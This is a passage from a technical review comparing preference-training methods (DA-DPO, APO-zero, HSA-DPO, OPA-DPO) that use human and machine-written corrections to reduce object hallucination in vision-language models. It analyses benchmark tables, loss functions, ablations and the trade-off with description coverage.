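Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner before-and-after result in *DA-DPO*. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons with ordinary DPO, which avoids the mismatched starting model and the complications of PPO. They also trained it on 10,000 of VLFeedback's AI rankings.

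| Training | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| Human comparisons, DPO | 33.7% | 50.8% | 58.3% |
| Human comparisons, DA-DPO | 27.6% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| AI rankings, DPO | 34.5% | 55.1% | 49.0% |
| AI rankings, DA-DPO | 29.7% | 53.0% | 48.3% |

Training on the human comparisons with ordinary DPO lowered the hallucination rate by 2.7 points on AMBER and raised it by 3.6 on Object HalBench. Chance could explain either change, since the standard error of a single score is about 1.5 points on AMBER's 1,004 images and 2.9 on Object HalBench's 300. Ten thousand comparisons therefore did little or nothing to reduce hallucination, even in a model from the same family as the one that wrote the answers. This supports Yu and colleagues' low opinion of the data.

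The DA-DPO results complicate that conclusion. The method estimates how easy each pair is by asking two existing models how far apart the chosen and rejected responses are. CLIP measures how much better the chosen response matches the image, and LLaVA measures how much more probable it is. Qiu and colleagues convert the two gaps to a common scale from 0 to 1, take a weighted average $d$, and use it to adjust DPO's constant $\beta$ for each pair:

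$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big((1+d)\,\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

For an easy pair, $d$ is close to 1 and the effective $\beta$ nearly doubles. The loss then flattens after a smaller change in the model, so easy pairs influence the rest of training less. The effective $\beta$ also rises by about half on average, so part of the effect could come from keeping the model closer to its starting point.

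With this change, the human comparisons cut the rate on AMBER by 8.8 points with almost no drop in coverage. They evidently contained information about hallucination that ordinary DPO did not extract. The number of comparisons needed to match 200 corrections therefore depends on the loss function as well as the data, and a loss function designed for comparisons might have produced a much smaller ratio than 11 to 1.

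Another of their experiments bears on the idea that close pairs teach more. They divided 180,000 pairs, in which the rejected answers came from a model with a degraded view of the image or from a language model that inserted errors, into four groups by CLIP's estimate of the gap between the two answers. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each group with ordinary DPO. On Object HalBench, 41.3% of responses had a hallucination after training on the pairs with the smallest gaps, and the rate rose to 43.0%, 51.0% and 52.7% as the gaps widened. The difference between the first and last groups is too large to be chance. But the rate on AMBER was about 38% for all four groups, and dividing the pairs by LLaVA's estimate produced no clear trend on Object HalBench. Close pairs can help, but CLIP measures only one kind of closeness.

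### Corrections and AI rankings

Two other studies compare RLHF-V's corrections with AI rankings on the same model and reach different conclusions. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on the 1,400 corrections and on a subset of VLFeedback. The rankings improved the model more consistently across four benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of tasks in VLFeedback, whose 80,000 instructions include questions about documents, medical images and driving decisions. The original corrections mostly concern everyday scenes.

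VLFeedback ranks answers by the average of three scores rather than focusing on hallucination. For each instruction, GPT-4V scored four models' answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Four answers yield up to six pairs, so the number of items depends on whether one counts instructions or pairs. On 100 sampled comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 83.1% of the time.

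The comparison by Amirloo and colleagues described earlier favoured the corrections on hallucination. This is better evidence of a per-item advantage than the 200-against-2,200 test, because the number of items, the starting model and the loss were the same. However, VLFeedback's answers came from 12 different models.

In their second experiment, that advantage disappeared when the rankings covered the model's own fresh answers. This suggests that who wrote the text matters at least as much as whether the annotator edits or ranks it.

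### Revised and judged answers in a text-only model

The closest controlled test used a text-only model. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, built four sets of about 30,000 preference pairs from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. GPT-4-turbo did all the revising and all the judging of the model's own answers.

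In the first set, Llama wrote an answer and GPT-4-turbo improved it, with instructions to change as little as possible. In the second, Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo chose the better one. The third used existing judgements of other models' answers. In the fourth, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answer without seeing Llama's, which was always the rejected one. RLHF-V lacks a control like the fourth set, which supplies a better answer without keeping the rest of the text the same.

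The team trained on each set with several losses, including ordinary DPO and their own APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\rho(y_w)) + \sigma(\beta\rho(y_l))$$

Unlike DPO, APO-zero separately pushes the chosen answer's probability above its starting value and the rejected answer's probability below its own, so it directly opposes the likelihood displacement described earlier. The table shows the change in accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

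| Training pairs | June, DPO | June, APO-zero | August, DPO | August, APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answers | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Judged answers from Llama | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Judged answers from other models | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |
| Chosen answers written afresh by GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

Revised answers gave the largest improvement on both versions, but only with APO-zero. With ordinary DPO, they did worse than judged answers on the June version and about equally well on the August version. During DPO training, the reward for the chosen answers rose at first, as it did with APO-zero, but then fell towards the level seen with a loss designed to make even the chosen answers less likely. This fits the concern that near-identical pairs are prone to displacement, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test whether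 displacement caused the poor June result.

The headline figure of 7.65 also makes the advantage with APO-zero look more secure than it is. Each number in the table is the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen on the test itself. The June version has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the 3-point lead over judged answers is just under the usual threshold for significance by Wang's rule. On the August version, the lead was 0.6 points. The averages over all 18 checkpoints are better evidence of a modest benefit, with leads of 2.9 and 2.2 points on the two versions.

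The results varied by test. On the June version, revised answers raised trivia accuracy from 34.3% to 49.2%, while judged answers raised it to 42.4%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, revised answers lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 39.0%, while judged answers lowered it to 42.0%. Judged answers also did better on DROP, a reading test. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers without a reference, judged answers gained 5.5 points with APO-zero and revised answers gained 5.1.

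The results for GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers are much clearer. Training on them with either loss made Llama worse, even though GPT-4-turbo also wrote the revisions and the quality was probably similar. To improve Llama, a better answer also had to stay close to what Llama had written. This is good evidence for Yu and colleagues' argument that unrelated differences between two responses interfere with learning.

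### From revised text to corrected image descriptions

Corrections that stay close to the original response should also help vision-language models, and how much they help should also depend on the loss. RLHF-V used DPO and dense DPO, neither of which prevents the probability of the chosen response from falling. Training on the same corrections with a loss like APO-zero might work better.

The size of the advantage is unlikely to carry over, because these revisions were much less targeted than RLHF-V's. A revised answer and its original shared 43% of their distinct tokens, only slightly more than the 39% shared by two independent answers from Llama. Turning the original into the revision took an average of 1,108 single-character edits. In one example, GPT-4-turbo correctly changed the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also added a remark about Paris's reputation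 for food.

Such additions come from the instructions, which asked for clearer and more engaging answers as well as more correct ones. DPO on the revised pairs lengthened Llama's AlpacaEval answers by 966 characters, compared with 341 for DPO on the judged pairs. In an image description, that much extra text would add more claims that could be hallucinated. RLHF-V's annotators changed only the errors, so their corrections should carry less of this risk. The two responses in each of their pairs are also more alike, which could reduce unrelated differences but worsen displacement under DPO.

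The text experiment also doesn't test perception. Llama's input contained everything it needed to count the restaurants, but a vision-language model may be unable to make out the object an annotator names. If the vision encoder doesn't capture enough detail to identify the bakery's cake, changing "cat" to "cake" may only teach the model to guess "cake" in bakery windows. By contrast, a comparison between two of the model's own answers can only reward descriptions the model could already produce.

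## HSA-DPO: models find and rewrite the errors

RLHF-V's annotators had to find each error and then rewrite it. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, used AI models for both steps. The group, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, posted the paper in April 2024 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. Their method, hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO), also adjusts the loss for the severity of the errors. Training on the machine-written corrections lowered hallucination rates substantially, though part of the gain came from mentioning fewer objects. The severity weights made little difference in the original experiments and none in a 2026 re-run.

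### From GPT-4's labels to rewritten responses

The pipeline starts with 6,000 responses from the model to be trained. Of these, 5,000 are detailed image descriptions and 1,000 answer questions that require reasoning about an image. The images come from Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs in which people drew boxes around the contents and described what was in each box.

GPT-4 checked each description against the human-written region descriptions, without seeing the image. Xiao and colleagues considered these region descriptions more accurate than a model's reading of the image. GPT-4V checked the reasoning answers against the images. The "AI feedback" therefore includes a good deal of human annotation, written years earlier for other purposes.

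For each sentence with an error, GPT-4 added a tag (object, attribute or relationship), an explanation and a severity score. Minor errors, such as a slightly wrong colour, score 1. Moderate errors, which are noticeable but leave the scene understandable, score 2. Major errors, which change what the viewer would take the scene to be, score 3. In the prompt's example of a woman holding a tennis racket, placing her on a tennis court instead of in a stadium is major, putting the racket in the wrong hand is moderate, and getting the colour of the chairs wrong is minor. The major rating is debatable, since a tennis player in a stadium is probably standing on a tennis court. Region descriptions also rarely mention everything in a photograph, so GPT-4 could flag a real object just because nobody had described it.

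Xiao and colleagues then used the labels to train a detector, starting from InternVL-Chat-Plus, an open vision-language model with 40 billion parameters. They tested it on 150 text segments they had labelled by hand. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 81 errors and 69 correct segments. The detector caught 72 of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 of the correct segments. GPT-4V, given two examples, caught 80 errors but wrongly flagged 54 correct segments. The detector was much weaker at naming the type of error, getting it right for 37 of 40 object errors but only 7 of 22 attribute errors and 9 of 19 relationship errors.

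These results slightly overstate the detector's performance, because the team used the same 150 segments to choose its base model and mix of training examples. But the detector also outperformed GPT-4V on MHaluBench, a separate benchmark, where it classified 86.9% of segments correctly, compared with 80.8% for GPT-4V.

In the last step, LLaVA-1.6-34B receives a response and the list of detected errors and writes a corrected version. The original and corrected responses form a preference pair, as in RLHF-V, but this is a looser form of span correction because the detector flags sentences and the rewriting model may change more than the wrong words.

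### Severity in the loss

In the notation used for DPO, the loss in the AAAI version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - S\,\rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_j$$

$T$ is the number of sentences in the rejected response, and $s_j$ is the detector's score for sentence $j$, which is 0 for a correct sentence. If $S = 1$, this is ordinary DPO.

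RLHF-V gives extra weight to the corrected tokens, but $S$ multiplies the log-ratio of the whole rejected response. In the bakery description, "red coat" would get the same weight as "cat". If the detector scores the first sentence 0 and the second sentence 3 for the cat, $S$ is 1.5. If the model had written four more correct sentences, $S$ would drop to 0.5 and the rejected response would count half as much as under ordinary DPO, although the cat is just as wrong. Averaging over sentences keeps long responses from getting high scores because of their length, but it also reduces the weight of a serious error in a long description.

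The weight also means that the text before the first edit no longer cancels exactly. That text has the same log-ratio in both responses, so it contributes $(1-S)$ times that log-ratio to the margin. Training therefore makes the opening, including the accurate sentence about the woman and her dog, less likely when $S = 1.5$ and more likely when $S = 0.5$. RLHF-V's division by $N$ has a similar but much smaller side effect. The $\beta \log Z(x)$ term no longer cancels either, so the derivation of DPO doesn't strictly cover this loss.

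It isn't clear whether the weights usually strengthen or weaken the push against the rejected response. The 2024 preprint describes scores from 1 to 4, averaged by length, so the weight can never be below 1. The AAAI formula can easily give a lower weight. GPT-4V's ratings of responses from the untrained LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 0.80 on the scale from 0 to 3. The training pairs include only responses with errors, so their average is probably higher, but many could still have weights below 1. For those pairs, HSA-DPO would behave like ACPO, which deliberately puts less weight on the rejected response.

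### Results and ablations

Xiao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 8,000 pairs for two epochs, or roughly 500 updates. They also trained it with parts of the method changed or removed.

| Training | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 51.0% | 46.3% |
| Rewriting without detection | 32.4% | 52.1% | 42.1% |
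| Coarse GPT-4V feedback | 27.3% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| Detection and rewriting, plain DPO | 15.5% | 47.8% | 6.7% |
| Detection and rewriting, HSA-DPO | 13.4% | 47.3% | 5.3% |

According to the paper's table, the full method cut the hallucination rate by 63% on AMBER and 89% on Object HalBench, but the text gives 36.1% and 76.3%. The AMBER baseline is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but their scores for the untrained model are the same as those Qiu and colleagues list for the 7-billion-parameter version. Yang and colleagues report a rate of 31.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model, and from that baseline the cut on AMBER would be 58%.

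Most of the improvement depends on the detector. When LLaVA-1.6-34B rewrote the responses without a list of errors, the AMBER rate fell by only 4 points. The same model wrote the chosen responses in both cases, so if the trained model had mainly been learning a larger model's style, rewriting without detection should have worked almost as well. In the detection test, LLaVA-1.6-34B flagged 146 of the 150 segments as hallucinated, which suggests that rewriting alone did worse because the model could hardly tell which parts of a response needed correcting.

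The coarse-feedback row shows whether preference training on any AI feedback would have helped as much. In that run, GPT-4V gave feedback on whole responses, and the hallucination rate ended up far higher than with detection and rewriting. The fair comparison is with plain DPO, because coarse feedback has no sentence scores for calculating a severity weight. The gap in that comparison is 11.8 points on AMBER.

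But the gap doesn't measure the value of finer feedback alone. The detector's training labels drew on human region descriptions, and the detector produced far fewer false positives than GPT-4V, so the finer feedback was probably more accurate as well. The chosen responses were also rewrites instead of the better of several existing answers. The description of the ablation doesn't specify whose answers GPT-4V judged or how many pairs there were. A cleaner test would sample two responses from LLaVA, score both with the detector, and train on pairs with the lower-severity response as the chosen one.

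The comparison also depends on coverage. Coarse feedback lowered the hallucination rate by 9 points and raised coverage from 51.0% to 53.6%. The corrections lowered the rate by more than twice as much, but coverage fell to 47.8%. A user who wants complete descriptions might prefer the model trained on coarse feedback.

The experiments on Qwen-VL-Chat are better evidence for the corrections. Xiao and colleagues reran the pipeline on that model's own responses and trained the model on 6,000 pairs. With plain DPO, the AMBER rate fell from 31.0% to 19.7% and coverage stayed at 53.2%. Silkie, the same model trained on VLFeedback's AI rankings, had a rate of 29.0% and coverage of 55.8%. The 6,000 corrections reduced hallucination much more than VLFeedback's far larger set of rankings, though those rankings did not target only hallucination.

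The severity weights had little effect. On LLaVA they lowered the AMBER rate by 2.1 points, just under two standard errors, and the Object HalBench rate by four responses out of 300. On Qwen-VL-Chat the AMBER rate was 19.0% with the weights and 19.7% without them.

The gains were also uneven across types of error. On AMBER's yes/no questions, the trained LLaVA improved most at judging whether objects exist and how many there are, and only a little at judging relations and actions. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to relationship errors being scarce in the training pairs and hard to correct. The detector also had trouble recognising these errors, which may have contributed.

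After training, the model mentioned fewer false objects in its descriptions, but on POPE's hardest split it accepted nearly three times as many when asked about them. Its F1 score barely changed, from 84.5 to 84.9, because precision fell from 91.0% to 80.2% while recall rose from 78.8% to 90.1%. The split has 1,500 questions about absent objects, so these figures imply that the model wrongly answered yes to about 8% of them before training and 22% afterwards.

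### Scale and cost

Hallucination on Object HalBench fell steadily as the number of pairs grew. LLaVA trained on 8,000 pairs had lower response-level and mention-level hallucination rates than GPT-4V. A pipeline makes datasets of this size practical. Xiao and colleagues compare the cost of 16,000 items from three sources.

| Source of feedback | Training time beforehand | Time per item | Cost of 16,000 items |
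|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | Over 20 seconds | $4,800 |
| GPT-4V | None | 8 seconds | $1,600 |
| Pipeline | 5.7 hours | 5 seconds | $600 |

The figure for people is the paper's estimate, not a result from its own annotation project. It works out at 30 cents per item, exactly what Sun and colleagues paid for each whole-response comparison in LLaVA-RLHF. If the estimate came from there, it is the price of choosing between two answers, and correcting one could cost considerably more. Twenty seconds is also very little time to check a paragraph against an image and rewrite it.

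The pipeline's $600 paid for GPT-4 and GPT-4V to label the first 6,000 responses. That cost is fixed, so further pairs need only the computing time to run the detector and the rewriter, which the table leaves out. For datasets under 6,000 items, direct feedback from GPT-4V is cheaper than the pipeline, at 10 cents per item. Human feedback, at 30 cents per item, is cheaper than the pipeline for datasets under 2,000 items, including one the size of RLHF-V's original 1,400 corrections.

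### A re-run on the released pairs

In *Beyond Seeing* (November 2026), Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 8,386 pairs that Xiao and colleagues had released. They compared plain DPO with the severity-weighted loss under the same settings and had other models check the pairs.

| Training | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
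|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 51.7% | 53.00% |
| Plain DPO | 25.2% | 49.9% | 37.67% |
| HSA-DPO | 25.1% | 50.0% | 38.00% |
| Checked pairs, no examples for the judges | 25.5% | 49.6% | 36.00% |
| Checked pairs, two examples for the judges | 26.9% | 50.4% | 40.33% |

Plain DPO and HSA-DPO differed by only one response out of 1,004 on AMBER and one out of 300 on Object HalBench, and each did better on one benchmark. These results and the small differences in the original ablations give little reason to think that the severity weights matter.

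Training on the pairs with plain DPO still helped, but it cut the AMBER rate by 30%, compared with 57% in the original paper. Alqahtani and colleagues trained for one epoch instead of two, so their model had about half as many updates. The rejected responses also seem to have come from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which may not make quite the same mistakes as the smaller one. The re-run didn't test these explanations separately, and it had only one run for each setting, so it's unclear how much the results vary by chance.

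Alqahtani and colleagues checked the pairs by giving each one, with its image, to two inexpensive commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini. They instructed the models to approve a correction if it clearly improved accuracy, kept the essential correct content and introduced no important new error. Both models rejected 568 pairs, or 7%. When the instructions included two worked examples, both rejected 1,254, or 15%.

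These figures are only a rough guide to how many corrections were bad. A single approval was enough to keep a pair, so the share that at least one judge rejected must be at least as high as the share discarded, and could be much higher. But the judges can be wrong, and no person audited their decisions. The result also depends heavily on the instructions, since adding two short examples to them more than doubled the rejections.

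As in RLHF-V, a missed error mostly cancels under plain DPO. But if the rewriter replaces "cat" with "plant" and the picture has no plant, training rewards a new hallucination. If the detector flags a true statement, the rewriter removes or changes it, and training makes that statement less likely. In the detector's own test, about one in eight flags was a false alarm. Enough false alarms would teach a model to leave out things that are in the picture.

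Alqahtani and colleagues also tried to repair the rejected pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrote the chosen responses, and another model, GPT-4.1 mini, approved 244 repairs in the first setting and 746 in the second. The final training sets had 8,062 and 7,874 pairs. For these runs the team replaced the severity weight with a margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda S/3]\big)$$

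A more severe error requires a larger gap between the two responses for the same loss. But with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, even the maximum severity of 3 subtracts only 0.05 from the quantity inside the sigmoid, which increases the initial gradient by about 2.5%. These runs therefore mostly test the checking and repair. The first did slightly better than plain DPO on Object HalBench and slightly worse on AMBER, and the second, with stricter checking and more repairs, did worse on both. Either this number of faulty pairs does little harm to DPO, or the judges weren't good at finding them.

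### Fewer errors or fewer objects

Coverage fell in every run on LLaVA-1.5 that used the corrections, by 3.7 points with HSA-DPO in the original paper and by 1.3 to 2.1 points in the re-run. The original model's responses also became 19% shorter in GPT-4V's severity test. Some of the drop in hallucination could therefore come from responses that describe less.

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found a way to estimate how much. Language models finish a response by producing a special end token. Lee raised that token's score by a constant at every step, so that the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped earlier, and adjusted the constant until the model named the same share of the real objects as a preference-trained version. Any hallucination that disappears this way disappears without training. If the trained model gains $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ points over the untrained one, and still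 leads by $\Delta_S$ points after the untrained one stops early, the share of the gain that stopping reproduces is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

Lee tested four public models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B, but not HSA-DPO. The table shows the three with large gains: RLAIF-V, trained on open-source AI feedback; CHAIR-DPO, trained on pairs chosen by CHAIR scores; and CSR, trained on its own ratings with help from CLIP. The fourth, HA-DPO, gained too little for the gain to be divided up reliably.

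| Model | Mention-level rate, COCO | Real objects named, COCO | Gain reproduced by stopping, COCO | Gain reproduced by stopping, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 61% | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 77% | 64% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 86% | 103% |

On a second set of 500 COCO images, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. Early stopping works this well because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description. The trained models also left out later objects more often, dropping 3 to 7% of the real objects in the first third of the untrained model's list but 36 to 51% of those in the last third.

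Comparing descriptions of equal length would have missed most of this. RLAIF-V's descriptions were slightly longer than the untrained model's (93 words against 90), but they named 2.2 kinds of object on average instead of 3.2. Lee also made the trained models write more by lowering the end token's score, but this recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost objects on COCO, and almost all the added mentions repeated something the description had already named.

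Lee's AMBER results allow a rough estimate of how much early stopping would contribute to the gains from training on the HSA-DPO data. In Lee's results, RLAIF-V lost 1.8 points of coverage, and stopping the untrained model early enough to match that coverage lowered its mention-level rate by 0.9 points. In Alqahtani and colleagues' re-run, plain DPO started from the same model and also lost 1.8 points of coverage, while its mention-level rate fell by 2.5 points, from 7.7% to 5.2%. Early stopping would therefore account for about a third of plain DPO's gain and about 40% of HSA-DPO's gain in the re-run.

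The original HSA-DPO model lost more coverage, but its mention-level rate also fell further, from 7.8% to 2.1%. Early stopping would explain about 2 of those 5.7 points, again around a third, if we interpolate between Lee's results for models with smaller and larger coverage losses. This estimate assumes that the 13-billion-parameter model responds to early stopping as the smaller one does.

So most of the improvement on AMBER probably isn't due to saying less. The drop on Object HalBench from 46.3% to 5.3% is harder to interpret, because that benchmark doesn't measure coverage and its response-level rate is especially sensitive to how many objects a description names. It also uses COCO objects, for which early stopping reproduced more of the gains in Lee's tests.

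Lee's experiments also help explain the odd POPE result. Lee matched each trained model's accuracy to within 0.8 points by changing only the untrained model's tendency to answer yes. After training, the original HSA-DPO model answered yes more often, while the re-run models answered yes slightly less often. Both changes can be explained without assuming that training made the models better or worse at perceiving the image.

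Methods other than preference training can also have this problem. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. On LLaVA-NeXT, the methods with lower hallucination rates also tended to name fewer real objects, with a correlation of 0.73. However, two of the six reduced hallucination without losing objects. Training on machine-written corrections can also achieve this, as Qwen-VL-Chat's coverage was unchanged after plain DPO.

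## OPA-DPO: corrections the model would not have written itself

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO works poorly with corrections the model in training did not write itself, whether they come from human annotators, as in RLHF-V, or from another model, as in HSA-DPO. In the January 2025 paper that introduced on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), they say a corrected response can be so improbable under the reference model that training barely makes it more likely. They therefore fine-tune the model on the corrections before applying DPO. With 4,800 items, this cut the hallucination rate on AMBER by two-thirds. It is much less certain that improbable text was the obstacle, especially for corrections that change only a few words.

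### The argument from KL divergence

Yang and colleagues call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, and off-policy if not. Their argument starts from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which DPO's training goal multiplies by $\beta$ to set the price of moving away from the reference model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

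Suppose the trained model gives the corrected response a fixed positive probability. As the reference model's probability for that response approaches zero, the fraction inside the logarithm grows without limit, and so does the penalty. The best model's probability for the response therefore also approaches zero, whatever its reward. DPO's exact solution leads to the same conclusion, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by finite factors, which leaves a zero probability at zero.

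This is correct in the limit as a response's probability approaches zero, but a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, and the divergence grows slowly as the response gets rarer. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in two requires a divergence of at least 6.2. Starting from one in a trillion, the minimum is 13.1, only about twice as much. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in OPA-DPO, the corresponding penalties are 0.6 and 1.3 units of reward.

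The definition also works badly for long text, because a fixed threshold would count many of a model's own paragraphs as off-policy. If a model gives each of 60 tokens a probability of 70%, the whole response has a probability of about one in two billion.

Whether DPO can learn a small edit depends on how probable the model found the new words where they appear. If the model gave "cat" 50% and "cake" 5% in the bakery description, the corrected word was ten times less likely than the original, a gap DPO can easily close. The strict result would apply only if the model had given "cake" a probability close to zero. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) makes a milder form of the objection, describing edited responses as only partly outside what the model would write.

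Yang and colleagues also argue that the training signal disappears. In each update, DPO multiplies its push by

$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

This factor starts at 0.5, however rare the chosen response is, because both log-ratios start at zero. The concern is that the log-probability of a rare response jumps after a step or two, which pushes the factor towards zero while the response is still too unlikely for the model to produce.

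Whether that happens depends on how much text the correction changes. Assume $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected response's probability stays the same. If the correction replaces one word and training raises that word's probability from 0.1% to 10%, the factor falls from 0.50 to 0.39, so the update keeps most of its strength. If the correction replaces 20 words and each rises from 0.1% to 1%, the factor falls to 0.01, and training almost stops while every new word is still improbable. The argument therefore works well against wholesale rewriting but only weakly against RLHF-V's short edits.

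### What DPO changed in practice

To test the argument, Yang and colleagues took 200 responses that GPT-4V had revised heavily and measured how probable the revised text was before and after training. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the text's average log-probability per token. They also measured the KL divergence between models at each token. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it averaged 0.039 after DPO, 0.276 after fine-tuning on the corrections, and 0.371 after fine-tuning followed by DPO.

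This shows that DPO made a small change, but the KL penalty may not be the reason. The peak learning rate was 20 times higher in the fine-tuning stage than in the preference stage, which alone could explain much of the difference. Choosing heavily revised responses also favours the argument, because those corrections should be the hardest to learn with DPO.

After fine-tuning, the preference stage halved the hallucination rate on AMBER, even though it changed the model's probabilities by only 0.025, less than DPO had changed those of the original model.

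### Fine-tuning first

OPA-DPO begins with LLaVA-1.5's own answers to 4,800 prompts about images. GPT-4V receives each answer with the image, the prompt and a reference answer from another dataset. It scores every sentence from 1 (completely wrong) to 4 (correct), classifies each error as a misreading of the image or faulty language, and rewrites wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.

GPT-4V can also add missing information. In one example, LLaVA described a man playing a video game in a living room. GPT-4V changed the potted plant in the description to a vase of flowers and added a sentence about the Christmas tree and decorations. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-4V's feedback on this image also contained hallucinations.

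The model then trains for two epochs on the revised answers and the reference answers, as ordinary examples of good output. This is meant to make the corrections on-policy. The fine-tuned model becomes the new reference model for four epochs of preference training. For a revised answer $y_r$ and the model's original answer $y_g$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_h(y_r \mid x) - \rho_h(y_g \mid x)]\big) - 0.2\,\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_m(y_r \mid x) - \rho_m(y_r \mid x')]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

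The first term is DPO with sentence weights, denoted by the subscript $h$. In the second, $x'$ is the same input with 30% of the image's pixels masked, so the model is trained to give the revised answer a higher probability when the whole image is visible. The subscript $m$ denotes a weight of 3 on sentences where the model misread the image and 1 on all others. The last term is an anchor that keeps the revised answer from losing probability. Three matching terms, without sentence weights, use the reference answer instead of the revised one.

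Yang and colleagues say they follow RLHF-V in concentrating on the errors, but the weights in the first term oddly favor correct sentences. Their appendix gives correct sentences a weight of 2.5, minor errors 2, major errors 1.5 and completely wrong sentences 1. In the bakery description, the accurate first sentence would get the highest weight, which does little harm because text before the first edit cancels out. If the error came first, the accurate sentences after it would count for more than the correction.

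### Results with and without each step

| Training | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
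| Preference training only | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| Both | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

Using both steps worked much better than using either alone. But preference training without the fine-tuning step still lowered the smaller model's hallucination rate on AMBER by 12 points and more than halved it on Object HalBench. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that learning effectively from off-policy corrections is "nearly impossible", or with the Microsoft Research blog's statement that standard DPO shows "little improvement" on them.

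If fine-tuning works by making the corrections learnable, preference training should achieve more after fine-tuning than without it. On AMBER it did in relative terms, cutting the smaller model's hallucination rate by 35% without fine-tuning and 50% after it, and the larger model's by 14% without and 40% after. On Object HalBench, the larger model's cut rose from 36% to 48%, but the smaller model's fell from 59% to 54%. In percentage points, the smaller model's gains on AMBER from each step alone add up almost exactly to its gain from both together.

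The larger model's results therefore support the theory, but the smaller model's results are equally consistent with fine-tuning and DPO each adding a separate improvement. No run tests whether fine-tuning on other accurate descriptions would have prepared the model for DPO as well as these corrections did.

HSA-DPO is also a partial counterexample. It had no fine-tuning step, yet its reported AMBER rate and coverage for the larger model were within about a point of OPA-DPO's. However, it used more items, and the later re-run on the smaller model gained much less.

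Fine-tuning removed a third of the smaller model's hallucinated responses on AMBER and slightly raised coverage. Preference training then halved the hallucination rate, but coverage dropped by almost five points. Yang and colleagues describe the final model as slightly conservative and say that the details it leaves out are often not central, but sometimes they are. In one of their examples, a young man sits on some steps looking at his phone. The fine-tuned model mentions the phone, while the final model describes his sweatshirt, his backpack and the graffiti but not the phone.

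On POPE's hardest split, the smaller model answered yes less often, which raised its precision from 89.1% to 95.6% but lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6%. General helpfulness on LLaVA-Bench stayed at about 83.

### The weights, the image term and the anchor

Removing both sets of sentence weights raised the smaller model's hallucination rate from 11.6% to 12.6% on AMBER and from 13.0% to 17.0% on Object HalBench. The larger model's rates rose by 1.8 and 2.0 points. The AMBER difference for the smaller model is about one standard error, and the Object HalBench difference is 12 responses out of 300. All four differences favour the weights, so the weights may help modestly. But the ablation removed the image weights along with the severity weights, and only the image weights put extra emphasis on the sentences with errors, so the result is poor evidence that weighting by severity helps.

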